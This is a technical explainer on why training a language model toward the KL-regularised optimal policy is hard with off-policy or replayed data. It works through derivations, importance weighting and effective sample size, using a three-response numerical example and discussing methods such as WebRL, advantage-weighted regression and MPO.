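# Why minimising KL divergence toward an optimal policy is hard with off-policy data

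## What is the optimal policy, and what does it mean to train toward it?

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a person or a program scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers apply it to large language models that have already learned to imitate text, to make their answers more helpful or to improve their mathematics, code and use of software tools. In the form regularised by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, the algorithm also subtracts a penalty for moving away from a fixed starting model. With this penalty, the optimal policy has an exact formula, so training amounts to moving the model toward a target that one can write down. A natural way to do this is to minimise the KL divergence between the model and the target, but a KL divergence is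 an average over samples from one particular distribution, and stored or stale data usually come from a different one.

A language model that answers a prompt x with a response y is a policy, meaning that it assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response. The model being trained is written π_θ, where θ is its adjustable parameters. A reward function r(x,y) scores the response. It may be a second model fitted to human preferences, or a program that checks whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right. Training also penalises π_θ for departing from a fixed reference policy, π_ref. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (Tang, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes π_ref as usually the model produced by supervised fine-tuning, which is also where reinforcement learning starts.

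The behaviour distribution, ν, is the distribution that the training responses come from. Its source can be the current model, an older copy of it, a replay buffer of past attempts, human writers, another model or a mixture of these. Data are on-policy if they are sampled from the current policy, π_θ, and off-policy otherwise. In *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) say that a batch has a policy lag of k if the policy from k updates earlier generated it, and that any lag above zero introduces an off-policy component. They add that even at lag zero, the software that generates text and the software that trains the model may compute different probabilities for the same tokens (the word fragments that make up a response).

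### The objective and its maximum

For a single prompt, the quantity to maximise is the regularised reward

J(π) = E_π[r(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E_π means an average over responses sampled from π. The KL divergence between any two distributions p and q is

KL(p ‖ q) = E_p[log p(y) − log q(y)].

KL(p‖q) is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise, and the samples always come from the distribution named first. The positive coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalises departing from the reference policy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) explains why one would want this penalty. Without it, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response (or on several, if they tie), even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

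Finding the maximum takes a few lines of algebra. Written out as a sum over responses, the objective is

J(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) ( r(x,y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ).

The reward r equals β log exp(r/β), so it can move inside the logarithm. With f(y) as shorthand for π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β), this gives

J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / f(y) ).

The sum would be a KL divergence if f were a probability distribution, but its values do not add up to one. Dividing them by their total, Z(x) = Σ_y f(y), turns f into a distribution:

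π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Now replace f with Z π*. The term log Z is the same for every response, so it comes out of the sum:

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*).

Only the second term depends on π. It is zero when π equals π* and lowers J for every other π, so π* is the unique optimal policy. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives the argument in this compact form. The only condition is that Z must be finite, which holds whenever the rewards have an upper limit, as Dymetman notes in *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026). Dymetman traces the formula to work on control theory by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007 and to Ziebart's maximum-entropy reinforcement learning of 2010, and remarks that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it independently.

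The optimal policy π* is the reference policy π_ref with the probability of each response multiplied by exp(r/β) and the results rescaled to sum to one. Lambert calls it the "reward-tilted reference" in *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training. It stays close to π_ref when β is large and concentrates on the highest-reward responses as β shrinks. Korbak and his co-authors read the same formula as Bayes' rule, with π_ref as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and π* as the posterior. A response with zero probability under π_ref also has zero probability under π*, however high its reward.

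Two more quantities follow. The soft value of a prompt, V*(x) = β log Z(x), is the highest regularised reward that any policy can reach on it. It differs from the expected reward of the optimal policy, because the penalty has already come off: V* equals the expected reward under π* minus β KL(π* ‖ π_ref). The advantage of a response is its reward minus the soft value, A*(x,y) = r(x,y) − V*(x). Since Z = exp(V*/β), the normalising constant disappears into the exponent:

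π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(A*(x,y)/β).

Taking logarithms gives β (log π*(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)) = A*(x,y). For the model in training, the log-ratio log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) measures how far training has moved the log-probability of a response. At the optimum, β times the log-ratio equals the advantage for every response that π_ref can produce. Squared-error methods use this equality as their training target.

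### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, a, b and c. The reference policy nearly always gives a, and only c earns a reward. Let β be 0.25, so a reward of 1 multiplies a probability by exp(4), or about 54.6.

| Response | π_ref | Reward | π_ref × exp(r/β) | π* | A* | exp(A*/β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.90 | 0 | 0.900 | 0.586 | −0.107 | 0.651 |
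| b | 0.09 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.059 | −0.107 | 0.651 |
| c | 0.01 | 1 | 0.546 | 0.355 | 0.893 | 35.5 |

The fourth column sums to Z = 1.536, and the soft value is V* = 0.25 × log 1.536 = 0.107. The optimal policy gives the rewarded response about 36% of the time, up from 1%. Responses a and b both lose about a third of their probability, and a stays ten times as likely as b because they have the same reward.

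The optimal policy gives a worthless answer nearly two times in three because of the KL penalty. A policy that always answered c would get a reward of 1 but incur a penalty of 0.25 × log 100 = 1.151, which leaves a regularised reward of −0.151. The reference policy does better, at 0.010, and π* reaches 0.107. How often the optimal policy gives c depends heavily on β. It does so less than 3% of the time at β = 1 and more than 99% of the time at β = 0.1.

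### Whole responses and single steps

So far an action has been a whole response, scored once at the end. This fits an agent that operates a web browser less well, because the agent acts many times and the page changes between actions. *WebRL* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) trains language models for such work. The state s is the HTML of the current page together with the history of earlier actions, an action a is a click or some typed text, and the reward is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise. The state includes the history because the page alone does not show how far the agent has come, as *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) explains.

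The formula for the optimal policy keeps its shape, π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp(A*(s,a)/β), but the advantage now looks ahead. If s′ is the state that follows the action,

A*(s,a) = r(s,a) + V*(s′) − V*(s).

In the middle of a task the reward is zero, so the advantage of a click is the change in soft value it causes. The soft value is again β times the logarithm of a normalising sum, this time over the actions available in the state. Each term in the sum contains the soft value of the state the action leads to. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) call this recursion the soft Bellman optimality equation in *Advantage Matching*.

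For a whole response, the reward is known once the response has been scored, so the only unknown in the advantage is a single number per prompt, V*(x). For a web agent, one must estimate a soft value for every page it passes through, and each of those depends on everything that could happen afterwards. The two versions agree if every action has a fixed result and later rewards count in full. The soft values in between then cancel, and the advantages along a trajectory add up to its total reward minus the soft value of the starting state. Do and colleagues use this connection to treat a complete trajectory as one "macro" action, so they don't need the intermediate values.

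### Two directions of the divergence

KL divergence is not symmetric, so there are two ways to measure how far the model in training is from the optimal policy. The forward KL is

KL(π* ‖ π_θ) = E_π*[log π*(y|x) − log π_θ(y|x)],

an average over samples from the optimal policy. The model appears only in the second term, so minimising the forward KL means maximising the expected log-likelihood of responses drawn from π*, which is the starting point for weighted-likelihood training. The reverse KL is

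KL(π_θ ‖ π*) = E_π_θ[log π_θ(y|x) − log π*(y|x)],

an average over samples from the policy in training. Both are zero only when π_θ = π*, but elsewhere they differ. In the three-response example, a model that starts at the reference policy has a forward KL of 0.993 and a reverse KL of 0.389. The forward direction charges heavily for the rarity of c, which π* often produces and the model almost never does. The reverse direction mostly registers that the model gives a and b too often.

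The derivation of π* has already settled which of the two belongs to reinforcement learning. Since J(π*) = β log Z, subtracting J(π) from it leaves

J(π*) − J(π) = β KL(π ‖ π*).

A policy's regularised reward falls short of the best attainable by exactly β times its reverse KL to the optimal policy. In the example, the reference policy falls short by 0.107 − 0.010 = 0.097, which matches β times its reverse KL, 0.25 × 0.389. Maximising regularised reward is therefore the same problem as minimising reverse KL, so "training toward the optimal policy" is meant literally. Do and colleagues prove the version for single steps, in which the shortfall is proportional to the reverse KL at each state, averaged over the states that the current policy visits. Both the states and the actions then have to come from the policy being trained.

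Theorists call this shortfall, summed over rounds of learning, KL-regularised regret. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) notes that an algorithm can have low KL-regularised regret without being optimal for ordinary regret, which counts only the reward. In the example, π* has zero KL-regularised regret but collects an average reward of 0.355 where 1 was available.

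All of this depends on the penalty. Lambert points out that many recent recipes have dropped it, including those for the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5 and Kimi K3, and that the equivalence with reverse KL does not hold for these recipes. When β is zero, the formula for π* is undefined, and the optimum is the collapsed policy that Korbak et al. describe.

### Why the formula does not supply samples

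Sampling responses from π* and training the model to imitate them is impractical because Z(x) sums over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 responses of 100 tokens alone, and computing the sum requires the reward of each. Generating one token at a time doesn't avoid this. Choosing the first token with the right probability requires the soft value of the text after each candidate token, which again sums over every possible continuation. Writing the formula in terms of the advantage doesn't remove the sum either, because A* contains V*, and V* is β log Z.

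Korbak and colleagues treat defining the target distribution and sampling from it as separate tasks. Defining the target is easy here. They list several techniques for sampling from it, the simplest of which is rejection sampling, which draws responses from π_ref and discards some of them. If the maximum reward is known, this yields exact samples from π* without computing Z. In the three-response example, one would keep every c and keep each a or b with probability exp(−4), about 1.8%. This takes an average of 35.5 draws for each response kept, and the number rises as good responses become rarer under the reference policy or as β shrinks. Exact sampling from π* is therefore possible in principle, but it requires many draws in just those cases where π* differs most from π_ref.

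### Why anyone wants off-policy data

Samples from the current policy don't have this obstacle, because the model can always generate more, but generating them takes much of the training time. *RollPacker* (2025) found that generating responses for training, called rollouts, took about 70% of the time in each training step for a model with 14 billion parameters, compared with 21–23% for the training computation. Gholipour and colleagues collected other measurements that reach over 90% for long outputs, though their own were 49% and 58%. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) observes that strictly on-policy training discards these responses after a few gradient steps.

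Many systems therefore generate and train at the same time, so that neither process waits for the other. This makes the data stale, because the learner may update the policy several times before it trains on a given rollout (*Asynchronous LLM Post-Training*, 2026). Developers can cap the lag, but according to *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026), a tighter cap can leave generation or training idle.

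The other motive is that successes can be scarce. Qi and colleagues' Llama-3.1-8B model completed 4.8% of the web tasks in their test set before training, and each attempt required a long, slow interaction with a website. Their replay buffer therefore keeps only the successful trajectories from earlier phases. *Succeed or Learn Slowly* (2025) takes a similar approach to controlling mobile apps, storing the 50 most recent successful steps for each task. In the three-response example, the reference policy produces c once in a hundred attempts on average. Someone who already has a c from an old run or a human expert would rather train on it than make another hundred attempts.

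## What data does maximising likelihood under the optimal policy require?

Minimising the forward KL means maximising the expected log-likelihood of responses drawn from π*, because the rest of the divergence does not depend on θ. For one prompt, the quantity to maximise is

E_π*[log π_θ(y|x)] = Σ_y π*(y|x) log π_θ(y|x).

With samples from π*, this would be plain supervised fine-tuning on those samples. Such samples are expensive, but π* equals π_ref exp(A*/β), and putting this into the sum gives

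Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(A*(x,y)/β) log π_θ(y|x) = E_π_ref[ exp(A*(x,y)/β) log π_θ(y|x) ].

The samples now come from the reference policy, which a developer can run at will, and each response is weighted by exp(A*/β). Qi and colleagues give the same derivation in an appendix. In the three-response example, each a or b has weight 0.651 and each c has weight 35.5. Since c makes up 1% of the draws, its share of the total weight is 0.355, which is its probability under π*. A model that can represent any distribution fits the weighted data best when it gives each response a probability equal to that response's share of the total weight. All the fitted probabilities below follow from this rule.

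### Old states are allowed, old actions are not

For a web agent, the objective contains a second average, over states s from some distribution d:

E_{s∼d} E_{a∼π_ref(·|s)}[ exp(A*(s,a)/β) log π_θ(a|s) ].

The derivation restricts only the inner average, so the actions must be sampled from π_ref, but the states may come from elsewhere. The divergence at a state is zero when the model matches π* there. If the model can match π* at every state, doing so minimises the whole average under any state distribution d that includes those states, so the states can come from a replay buffer.

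If the model cannot represent π*, the choice of d matters. Suppose an agent should click "submit" with probability 0.9 on one page and 0.1 on another, but the model cannot tell the two pages apart. The best fit is 0.5 if both pages are equally common in the data, and 0.82 if the first page accounts for nine tenths of the examples. Large language models can tell most pages apart, but they share parameters across states and train for a limited time, so some dependence on d probably remains.

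Using a stored page also requires drawing a new click from π_ref and estimating its advantage, because the click in the buffer came from whichever agent was running at the time. WebRL estimates advantage from the value of the next page and the final outcome of the attempt, and neither is available for a click that no agent has made. For ordinary text, the next state is known because it is the old text with one more token, but its soft value still has to be estimated.

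### Three objections

Qi and colleagues rejected this objective in favour of a squared error on log-probabilities, and their appendix gives three reasons. The data must follow π_ref. Earlier successes that π_ref seldom reproduces rarely appear among the samples, so the model forgets them further. And the objective cannot lower the probability of an action with a negative advantage. (They also note that other researchers have used squared error as a distance between policies, which is no argument against the KL divergence.)

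The first reason is correct for the objective as it stands. If the actions come from a distribution other than π*, the average over the data is no longer the forward KL to π*, and the best fit is no longer π*. As explained above, this restriction applies only to the actions, not the states. Importance weights can in principle remove it, but they increase variance.

The second reason concerns the number of samples. The weight of 35.5 exactly compensates for the rarity of c on average, but not necessarily in a finite batch. The table shows what the model learns from 50 draws from π_ref, assuming that a and b appear in their usual ratio of ten to one.

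| Number of c in 50 draws | Probability of such a batch | Fitted a | Fitted b | Fitted c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.605 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.306 | 0.430 | 0.043 | 0.527 |
| 2 | 0.076 | 0.278 | 0.028 | 0.695 |
| Target π* | | 0.586 | 0.059 | 0.355 |

No batch of 50 draws gives the correct probability of c. The fitted value is either zero or more than a half. It takes about 300 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing c at least once.

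Forgetting makes this worse, because in WebRL the reference policy is the model from the previous phase of training. If that model has nearly lost the skill and gives c a probability of 0.0001, fifty draws will miss c 99.5% of the time. But the optimal policy also changes, and now gives c a probability of only 0.005. This drop comes from the choice of reference policy, so it affects any objective with the same optimum π*, including the squared error that Qi and colleagues prefer.

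The third reason is partly right. Every weight is positive, so the update from a sampled response, taken by itself, always raises that response's probability. But probabilities sum to one, so raising the probability of responses with large weights can lower the probability of those with small weights. Suppose the model computes its probabilities from one adjustable score per response, called a logit. The expected gradient of the objective with respect to the logit of y is π*(y|x) − π_θ(y|x). When the model starts at the reference policy, this is −0.314 for a, −0.031 for b and +0.345 for c. The probability of a therefore falls, even though a accounts for nine draws in ten and always has a positive weight.

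Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*, derive a similar expression for training weighted by the reward itself. If J is the average reward of the policy that generated the data, a response with zero reward has an expected gradient of −J π_θ(y|x), so training lowers its probability even though it contributes nothing to the loss.

In a batch without successes, though, the complaint is accurate. The model can only move probability toward actions in the batch, so the probability of a rises from 0.90 to about 0.91 despite its negative advantage, and that of c falls to zero. Qi and colleagues describe this case when they warn that the objective may raise the probability of bad actions if correct ones are hard to sample. Their stronger claim, that the objective cannot lower the probability of bad actions, does not hold in expectation.

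Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, start from a similar complaint about this family of methods and then find the failures hidden inside the objective. Let s(y) be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and use it as the weight. Since s = 1 − (1 − s),

E_π_ref[s log π_θ] = −E_π_ref[(1 − s) log π_θ] − KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ) + constant.

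The left side raises the probability of successes and ignores failures, while the right side lowers the probability of failures and keeps everything else near the reference policy. The two sides are equal on average, and also on a single batch if the same samples are used to estimate the KL term. They can differ on a single batch if the KL term is computed over all responses instead of the sampled ones. A batch of 50 failures then gives no update from the left side, but the right side still gives a useful one, lowering a and b while the KL term protects c. Abdolmaleki et al. weight the two kinds of feedback separately and report stable learning from failures alone, as long as the KL term is included. The weakness therefore comes from estimating the forward KL with a few positively weighted samples, and a different estimate of the same quantity can avoid it.

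### What happens if one ignores the mismatch

Now suppose a developer has a replay buffer in which successes are plentiful, with 20% a, 20% b and 60% c. It is tempting to keep the weights exp(A*/β) and train on the buffer as if it had come from π_ref. The objective is then

Σ_y ν(y|x) exp(A*(x,y)/β) log π_θ(y|x),

and its best fit is proportional to ν exp(A*/β). The model gives c with probability 0.988 instead of 0.355, and a and b with 0.006 each, although π* makes a ten times as likely as b. The regularised reward of this policy is −0.135. The reference policy scored 0.010 before any training, so the model has become worse by the measure it was supposed to improve.

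A larger batch from π_ref would include the missing c, but a larger sample from the buffer only brings the model closer to the wrong target. That target is off by a factor of ν/π_ref for each response, which here is 0.22 for a, 2.2 for b and 60 for c. The weights already raise the probability of c because of its reward, and its overrepresentation in the buffer raises it again.

The result is still the exact solution to a different problem. Since exp(A*/β) is exp(r/β) divided by a constant, normalising ν exp(A*/β) gives the optimal policy for the same reward and β, but with ν as the reference policy. The developer has therefore penalised departures from the buffer rather than from the intended reference, π_ref.

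Whether this does harm depends on the purpose of the penalty. If the reward is reliable and is all that matters, a policy that succeeds 98.8% of the time is better than one that succeeds 35.5% of the time. But one reason to stay near π_ref is that rewards are often unreliable. In WebRL, a separate language model judges whether the agent has completed a task, and it was right on 79.4% of the attempts that Qi and colleagues labelled by hand. A buffer that stores every attempt such a judge accepts will also contain failed attempts that it wrongly accepted, and uncorrected training then favours those attempts twice.

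In *The Issue of Data Drifting in PPO*, Liu (2026) analyses the same mismatch for a related objective that contains the probability ratio π/π_ref directly. He notes that training data may come from several models or from human annotators whose distribution is unknown. The error takes a different form in this objective because it appears inside the exponential, but it typically also pushes the policy toward actions that are common in the data.

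### Making the data's own policy the reference

Uncorrected training on a buffer amounts to using the buffer as the reference, and Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019) do this deliberately in *Advantage-Weighted Regression* to reuse old data. They were improving on reward-weighted regression (2007), which fits a new policy to samples from the current one, weights each sample by the exponential of its return (the total reward that followed), and usually discards the data after one update. Importance weights would also have allowed reuse, but they wanted to avoid the variance of those weights.

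Let μ be the policy that produced the data. Peng and colleagues look for the policy that improves most on μ while its average KL divergence from μ stays below a limit. The solution has the familiar form, μ(a|s) exp(A^μ(s,a)/β) / Z(s), where A^μ is the return after an action minus the average return of μ from that state. Repeating the forward KL derivation with μ as the reference gives the training objective

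E_{s,a∼μ}[ exp(A^μ(s,a)/β) log π_θ(a|s) ].

This objective requires actions sampled from μ, which the stored actions already are. For a replay buffer, μ is the mixture of all the policies that contributed to it. The probabilities μ assigned to the actions aren't needed, which is convenient when people wrote part of the data. Each round of the algorithm adds new trajectories to the buffer, fits a value function to the returns in it, and then fits the policy with the weights above.

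On the three-response buffer, the average return is 0.6, so the advantages are −0.6, −0.6 and 0.4 and the weights are 0.091, 0.091 and 4.95. The fitted policy gives c with probability 0.988, the same as with uncorrected training. This is because changing the baseline multiplies all the weights for a prompt by the same factor, which cancels when the model normalises. Advantage-weighted regression therefore does the same calculation as uncorrected training, but the result is the solution to a different problem.

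The new problem differs from the original mainly in that its reference changes each round. Each round penalises departures from the current buffer, but not from the model where training began. In the simplest case, the buffer holds only samples from the latest policy and every fit is exact. The probability of c then rises from 0.01 under π_ref to 0.355 after one round, 0.968 after two and above 0.999 after three. In this case, k rounds produce the same policy as a single round with β divided by k. Keeping older data in the buffer slows this down. WebRL's reference policy also changes, but only once per phase.

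Replacing A* with A^μ also changes what the advantage measures. A* is defined for an agent that acts optimally after the current step, under the penalty, whereas A^μ is defined for one that keeps following the data policy. With a single response there are no later steps, so this difference disappears. For a web agent, a correct click can receive a small weight because the old agents that chose it usually made a mistake two pages later.

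Peng and colleagues make two smaller changes in their implementation. Weights based on A^μ do not average to one (in the example they average 3.0), and they leave out the factor 1/Z(s) that would correct this. *Continual Offline Reinforcement Learning via Diffusion-based Dual Generative Replay (2024)* writes the same projection with the factor. Omitting it gives some states more influence than others, which is harmless if the model can represent the target at every state, the same condition as for d. Peng and colleagues also cap the weights, because very large ones made the gradients explode. Capping changes the target itself. Training on samples from π_ref with weights capped at 10 would give c a probability of 0.134 instead of 0.355.

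Peng and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots and animated characters, where it was competitive with established algorithms. When trained only on a fixed dataset, it learned better policies than most off-policy methods.

### Drawing new actions at old states

*Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (MPO; Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues, 2018), a slightly older method, meets the requirement on actions directly. It takes states from a replay buffer, draws several actions at each one from the current policy, and scores them with a learned function Q(s,a) that predicts the total reward to follow. The target is the current policy multiplied by exp(Q/η) and normalised, where η has the same role as β. The new policy then maximises the weighted log-likelihood of the sampled actions. Because Q supplies the scores, MPO can use these actions without executing them in the environment.

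MPO thereby solves the problem of the stored page that needs a new click, but it has to rely on Q for actions that may never have occurred at that state. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this the basic difficulty of off-policy learning, because the policy may select an action that the data do not contain, and then there is no way to predict what would follow. Q still returns a value for such an action, and if that value is too high, the exponential weight magnifies the error. MPO limits the damage by bounding how far the policy may move in each round.

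Small samples remain a problem even when the actions are freshly drawn. *Relative Entropy Regularized Policy Iteration* (Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up to MPO, reports that the likelihood step can overfit the sampled actions. The policy then collapses onto the best sampled action, even when a better one exists. This is the same problem as in the batch of 50 draws without a c, but in robot control. Limiting the KL divergence between successive policies delays the collapse but does not always prevent it.

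### Imitating only the successes

With a reward of 0 or 1, the simplest weights are the rewards themselves. The developer samples responses, throws away the failures and fine-tunes on the rest. If the samples come from π_ref, the target is π_ref restricted to successful responses and rescaled, which is also the limit of π* as β goes to zero. In the example, this target policy always answers c. When several responses succeed, they keep their relative frequencies from π_ref.

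Wang, Chen and colleagues name several language-model recipes of this kind from 2022 and 2023, including STaR, RAFT, ReST and the rejection-sampling stage of Llama 2. All of them generate a large set of responses and then take many gradient steps on it, so most of the training uses stale data. The mismatch discussed above does not arise, because the reference is the older copy of the model that generated the data. Each stage moves the model toward a reward-weighted version of that copy, and the next stage starts from a new copy.

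Their theory covers a problem with one decision, a finite number of actions and a separate logit for each. For any fixed number of gradient steps per stage, the policy converges to the action with the highest reward as the number of stages grows, provided the learning rate is small enough and all average rewards are positive. Stale data can even speed up convergence. Suppose there are K actions and the best one starts with a small probability x. Training that refreshes its data after every step can stay near inferior actions for on the order of x^−(K−1) steps. With about 1/x steps per stage, the policy takes on the order of (1/x) log(1/x) steps to get close to the best action. For K = 3 and x = 0.01, ignoring constant factors, these are 10,000 and about 460 steps. These results use the exact expected gradient, so they exclude the possibility of a batch that happens to contain no success,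 which causes most of the harm in the three-response example.

The method is still in use for web agents. *WebGym* (Bai, Taymanov and colleagues, 2026) trains Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to operate websites from screenshots. The model attempts tasks, and training raises the log-likelihood of the actions in successful attempts and gives failed attempts zero weight. *WebGym* describes this as a thresholded version of reward-weighted regression. It also drops any step that left the screenshot unchanged, even in a successful attempt, because the untrained model often repeated useless actions and training without this filter only reduced the habit. Success on 1,167 test tasks, all on websites absent from training, rose from 26.2% to 42.9%.

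Bai and colleagues expected that a baseline, which would give failures a negative weight, could only improve the result. They left it out because training was more stable with only positive weights, and they did not compare the two. They kept the loss fixed and varied the data. The best success rate ranged from 31.0%, with half of the subject areas removed from the training tasks, to 42.9%, with all tasks included and a tighter limit on steps per attempt. When they favoured harder tasks, of which they had fewer, test performance began to fall after about 36,000 attempts. They attributed this to overfitting and suggested that a better loss function might prevent it, but they added more easy tasks instead.

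## Can importance weights repair the mismatch?

Training on a replay buffer with the weights exp(A*/β) misses the optimal policy by a factor of ν/π_ref for each response. Dividing by that factor removes the error. If the source ν can produce every response that π* can,

E_π*[∇ log π_θ(y|x)] = E_ν[ w(x,y) ∇ log π_θ(y|x) ], with w(x,y) = π*(y|x) / ν(y|x).

Both sides are the same sum over responses, because the ν in the average cancels the ν in the weight. The left side is the gradient of the expected log-likelihood under π*. The weighted gradient on stored data is therefore an unbiased estimate of it, meaning that the errors of individual batches average out to zero. Statisticians call the ratio w an importance weight. Here it equals

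w(x,y) = ( π_ref(y|x) / ν(y|x) ) exp(A*(x,y)/β).

In the replay buffer with 20% a, 20% b and 60% c, the weights are 2.93, 0.293 and 0.592. A stored success now counts for less than a stored a, because the buffer contains a larger share of successes than π* would produce. Multiplying each weight by the response's share of the buffer gives 0.586, 0.059 and 0.355, which are the probabilities under π*.

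*Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization* (Zhu, Guo et al., 2025) uses this correction to train diffusion language models, which start from a masked text and can fill in its tokens in any order. An older copy of the model, π_old, generates several responses to each prompt, and each response gets a weight proportional to exp(r/β) π_ref/π_old. Accuracy on reasoning benchmarks was up to 39.6 percentage points higher than with earlier reinforcement learning methods for such models, but this compares complete methods, so it does not isolate the effect of the weights.

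### What one must know about the data

The condition on ν rules out some common datasets. A buffer that keeps only successes, like WebRL's, contains neither a nor b, although π* gives them a combined probability of 0.645. A model fitted to such a buffer always outputs c, whatever the weights.

The weight also has ν in its denominator, so computing it requires the probability that the source produced each response. For human text, this probability is unknown. A developer could fit a model to the text and use its probabilities, but errors multiply along a response. If the fitted model underestimates every token's probability by 1%, the weight of a 200-token response is too large by a factor of 7.5. Another company's model does have exact probabilities, but its interface may return only the text.

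*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) treats π_ref as the source of stored preference data and weights each response by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under π_ref. These weights are exact if π_ref generated the responses. If a different distribution ν generated them, the weighted data still differ from the current policy's distribution by a factor of ν/π_ref.

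Even when developers generate responses with their own model, the recorded probabilities can be wrong. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) lists several ways this happens. Some systems sample only from the most likely tokens but report probabilities that ignore this restriction. Others convert the response to text and back, which can change how it splits into tokens. If the system discards responses according to their reward, the remaining ones no longer follow the model's distribution. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a system that updates the model partway through generating a response, so a single response may come from several versions of the model. The system then has to record each token's probability as it generates the token.

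Importance weighting is harder when the replay buffer mixes responses from several policies. The denominator of each weight can be the response's probability under the policy that generated it. *Policy Gradient with Active Importance Sampling* (Papini, Manganini and colleagues, 2024) describes a common alternative, the balance heuristic, which treats the buffer as a single mixture and uses the response's probability under that mixture. This requires the probability of every response under every contributing policy, so the developer must keep the old policies and run them on each other's responses.

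### Effective sample size

An unbiased estimate can still be useless if a few responses carry most of the weight. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size, which for n weighted responses is

ESS = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i².

The effective sample size (ESS) equals n if all weights are equal and approaches 1 if one response dominates. Since the weights average 1 under ν, ESS/n approaches 1/E_ν[w²] in a large sample. The second moment E_ν[w²] thus measures how many stored responses are worth one response from π*. The variance of the weights is E_ν[w²] − 1, which is also the chi-squared (χ²) divergence of π* from ν.

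| Data source | Weight of a | Weight of b | Weight of c | Second moment | Effective share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π_ref | 0.651 | 0.651 | 35.5 | 13.05 | 7.7% |
| Replay buffer | 2.93 | 0.293 | 0.592 | 1.94 | 51% |
| Half of each, as one mixture | 1.07 | 0.404 | 1.17 | 1.06 | 94% |

After importance weighting, data from π_ref have an effective sample size of only 7.7% of the actual sample, although they come from the distribution that the forward KL derivation started from. The off-policy buffer keeps 51%, because it contains many examples of the response that π_ref rarely produces. Weighting can therefore lose much less of the sample when the data favour good responses. The half-and-half mixture keeps 94%, since its proportions happen to be close to those of π*. That figure would fall to about 13% if each response were weighted using only its probability under the source that produced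 it, so the extra probabilities that the balance heuristic requires can be worth computing.

Papini et al. mention a related safeguard. If a share α of the data comes from the target distribution itself, no weight can exceed 1/α. When the weights target the current policy, adding fresh samples from it achieves this. For the forward KL, the target is π*, which is hard to sample from. Adding samples from π_ref instead gives a looser limit of max exp(A*/β)/α.

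With 50 responses from π_ref, the fitted probability of c typically differs from the correct 0.355 by 0.31. With 50 from the replay buffer it differs by about 0.08, and with 50 from π* itself by 0.07. Some error remains even with samples from π* because a finite sample is noisy. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proves that a finite batch usually gives a nonzero forward KL gradient even when the model already equals the target.

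An effective sample size computed from a batch can be unreliable. If 50 responses from π_ref contain no c, which happens 60.5% of the time, all the weights are 0.651 and the computed effective sample size is 50. A low value is therefore a warning, but a high value may only mean that the batch is missing the responses with large weights. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, raise the same objection to judging accuracy by the variance observed in the sample.

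### Long responses

The importance weight of a response with T tokens is a product of T ratios, one per token. If the ratios are independent, the second moment of the product is the product of their second moments (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*). Suppose each ratio has a second moment of 1.05, which for a single token would keep the effective sample size at about 95% of the actual one. For a 200-token response, the second moment is 1.05^200, so it takes about 17,300 stored responses to match one sampled from the target policy. At 400 tokens, it takes about 300 million.

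Length does not have this effect if the data come from π_ref, because the token ratios then multiply to exp(A*/β), which depends only on the response's final score. The weight of c is 35.5 whether c has ten tokens or ten thousand. Exponential growth comes from the other factor, π_ref/ν, when the source differs slightly from π_ref at many tokens, as old checkpoints and other models usually do.

*Sequential Controlled Langevin Diffusions* (Chen, Richter and colleagues, 2024) proves a corresponding limit for estimates of a KL divergence, in the setting of algorithms that gradually move samples from a simple distribution to a complicated one. For I independent copies of a problem, the relative error of the weighted KL estimate (its standard deviation divided by the true divergence) is at least c(χ² + 1)^(I/2), where c is a positive constant and χ² + 1 is the second moment of the weights for one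 copy. If that second moment is 1.05 and there are 200 copies, the term multiplying c is about 130. Since error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, offsetting this factor takes about 17,300 times as many samples.

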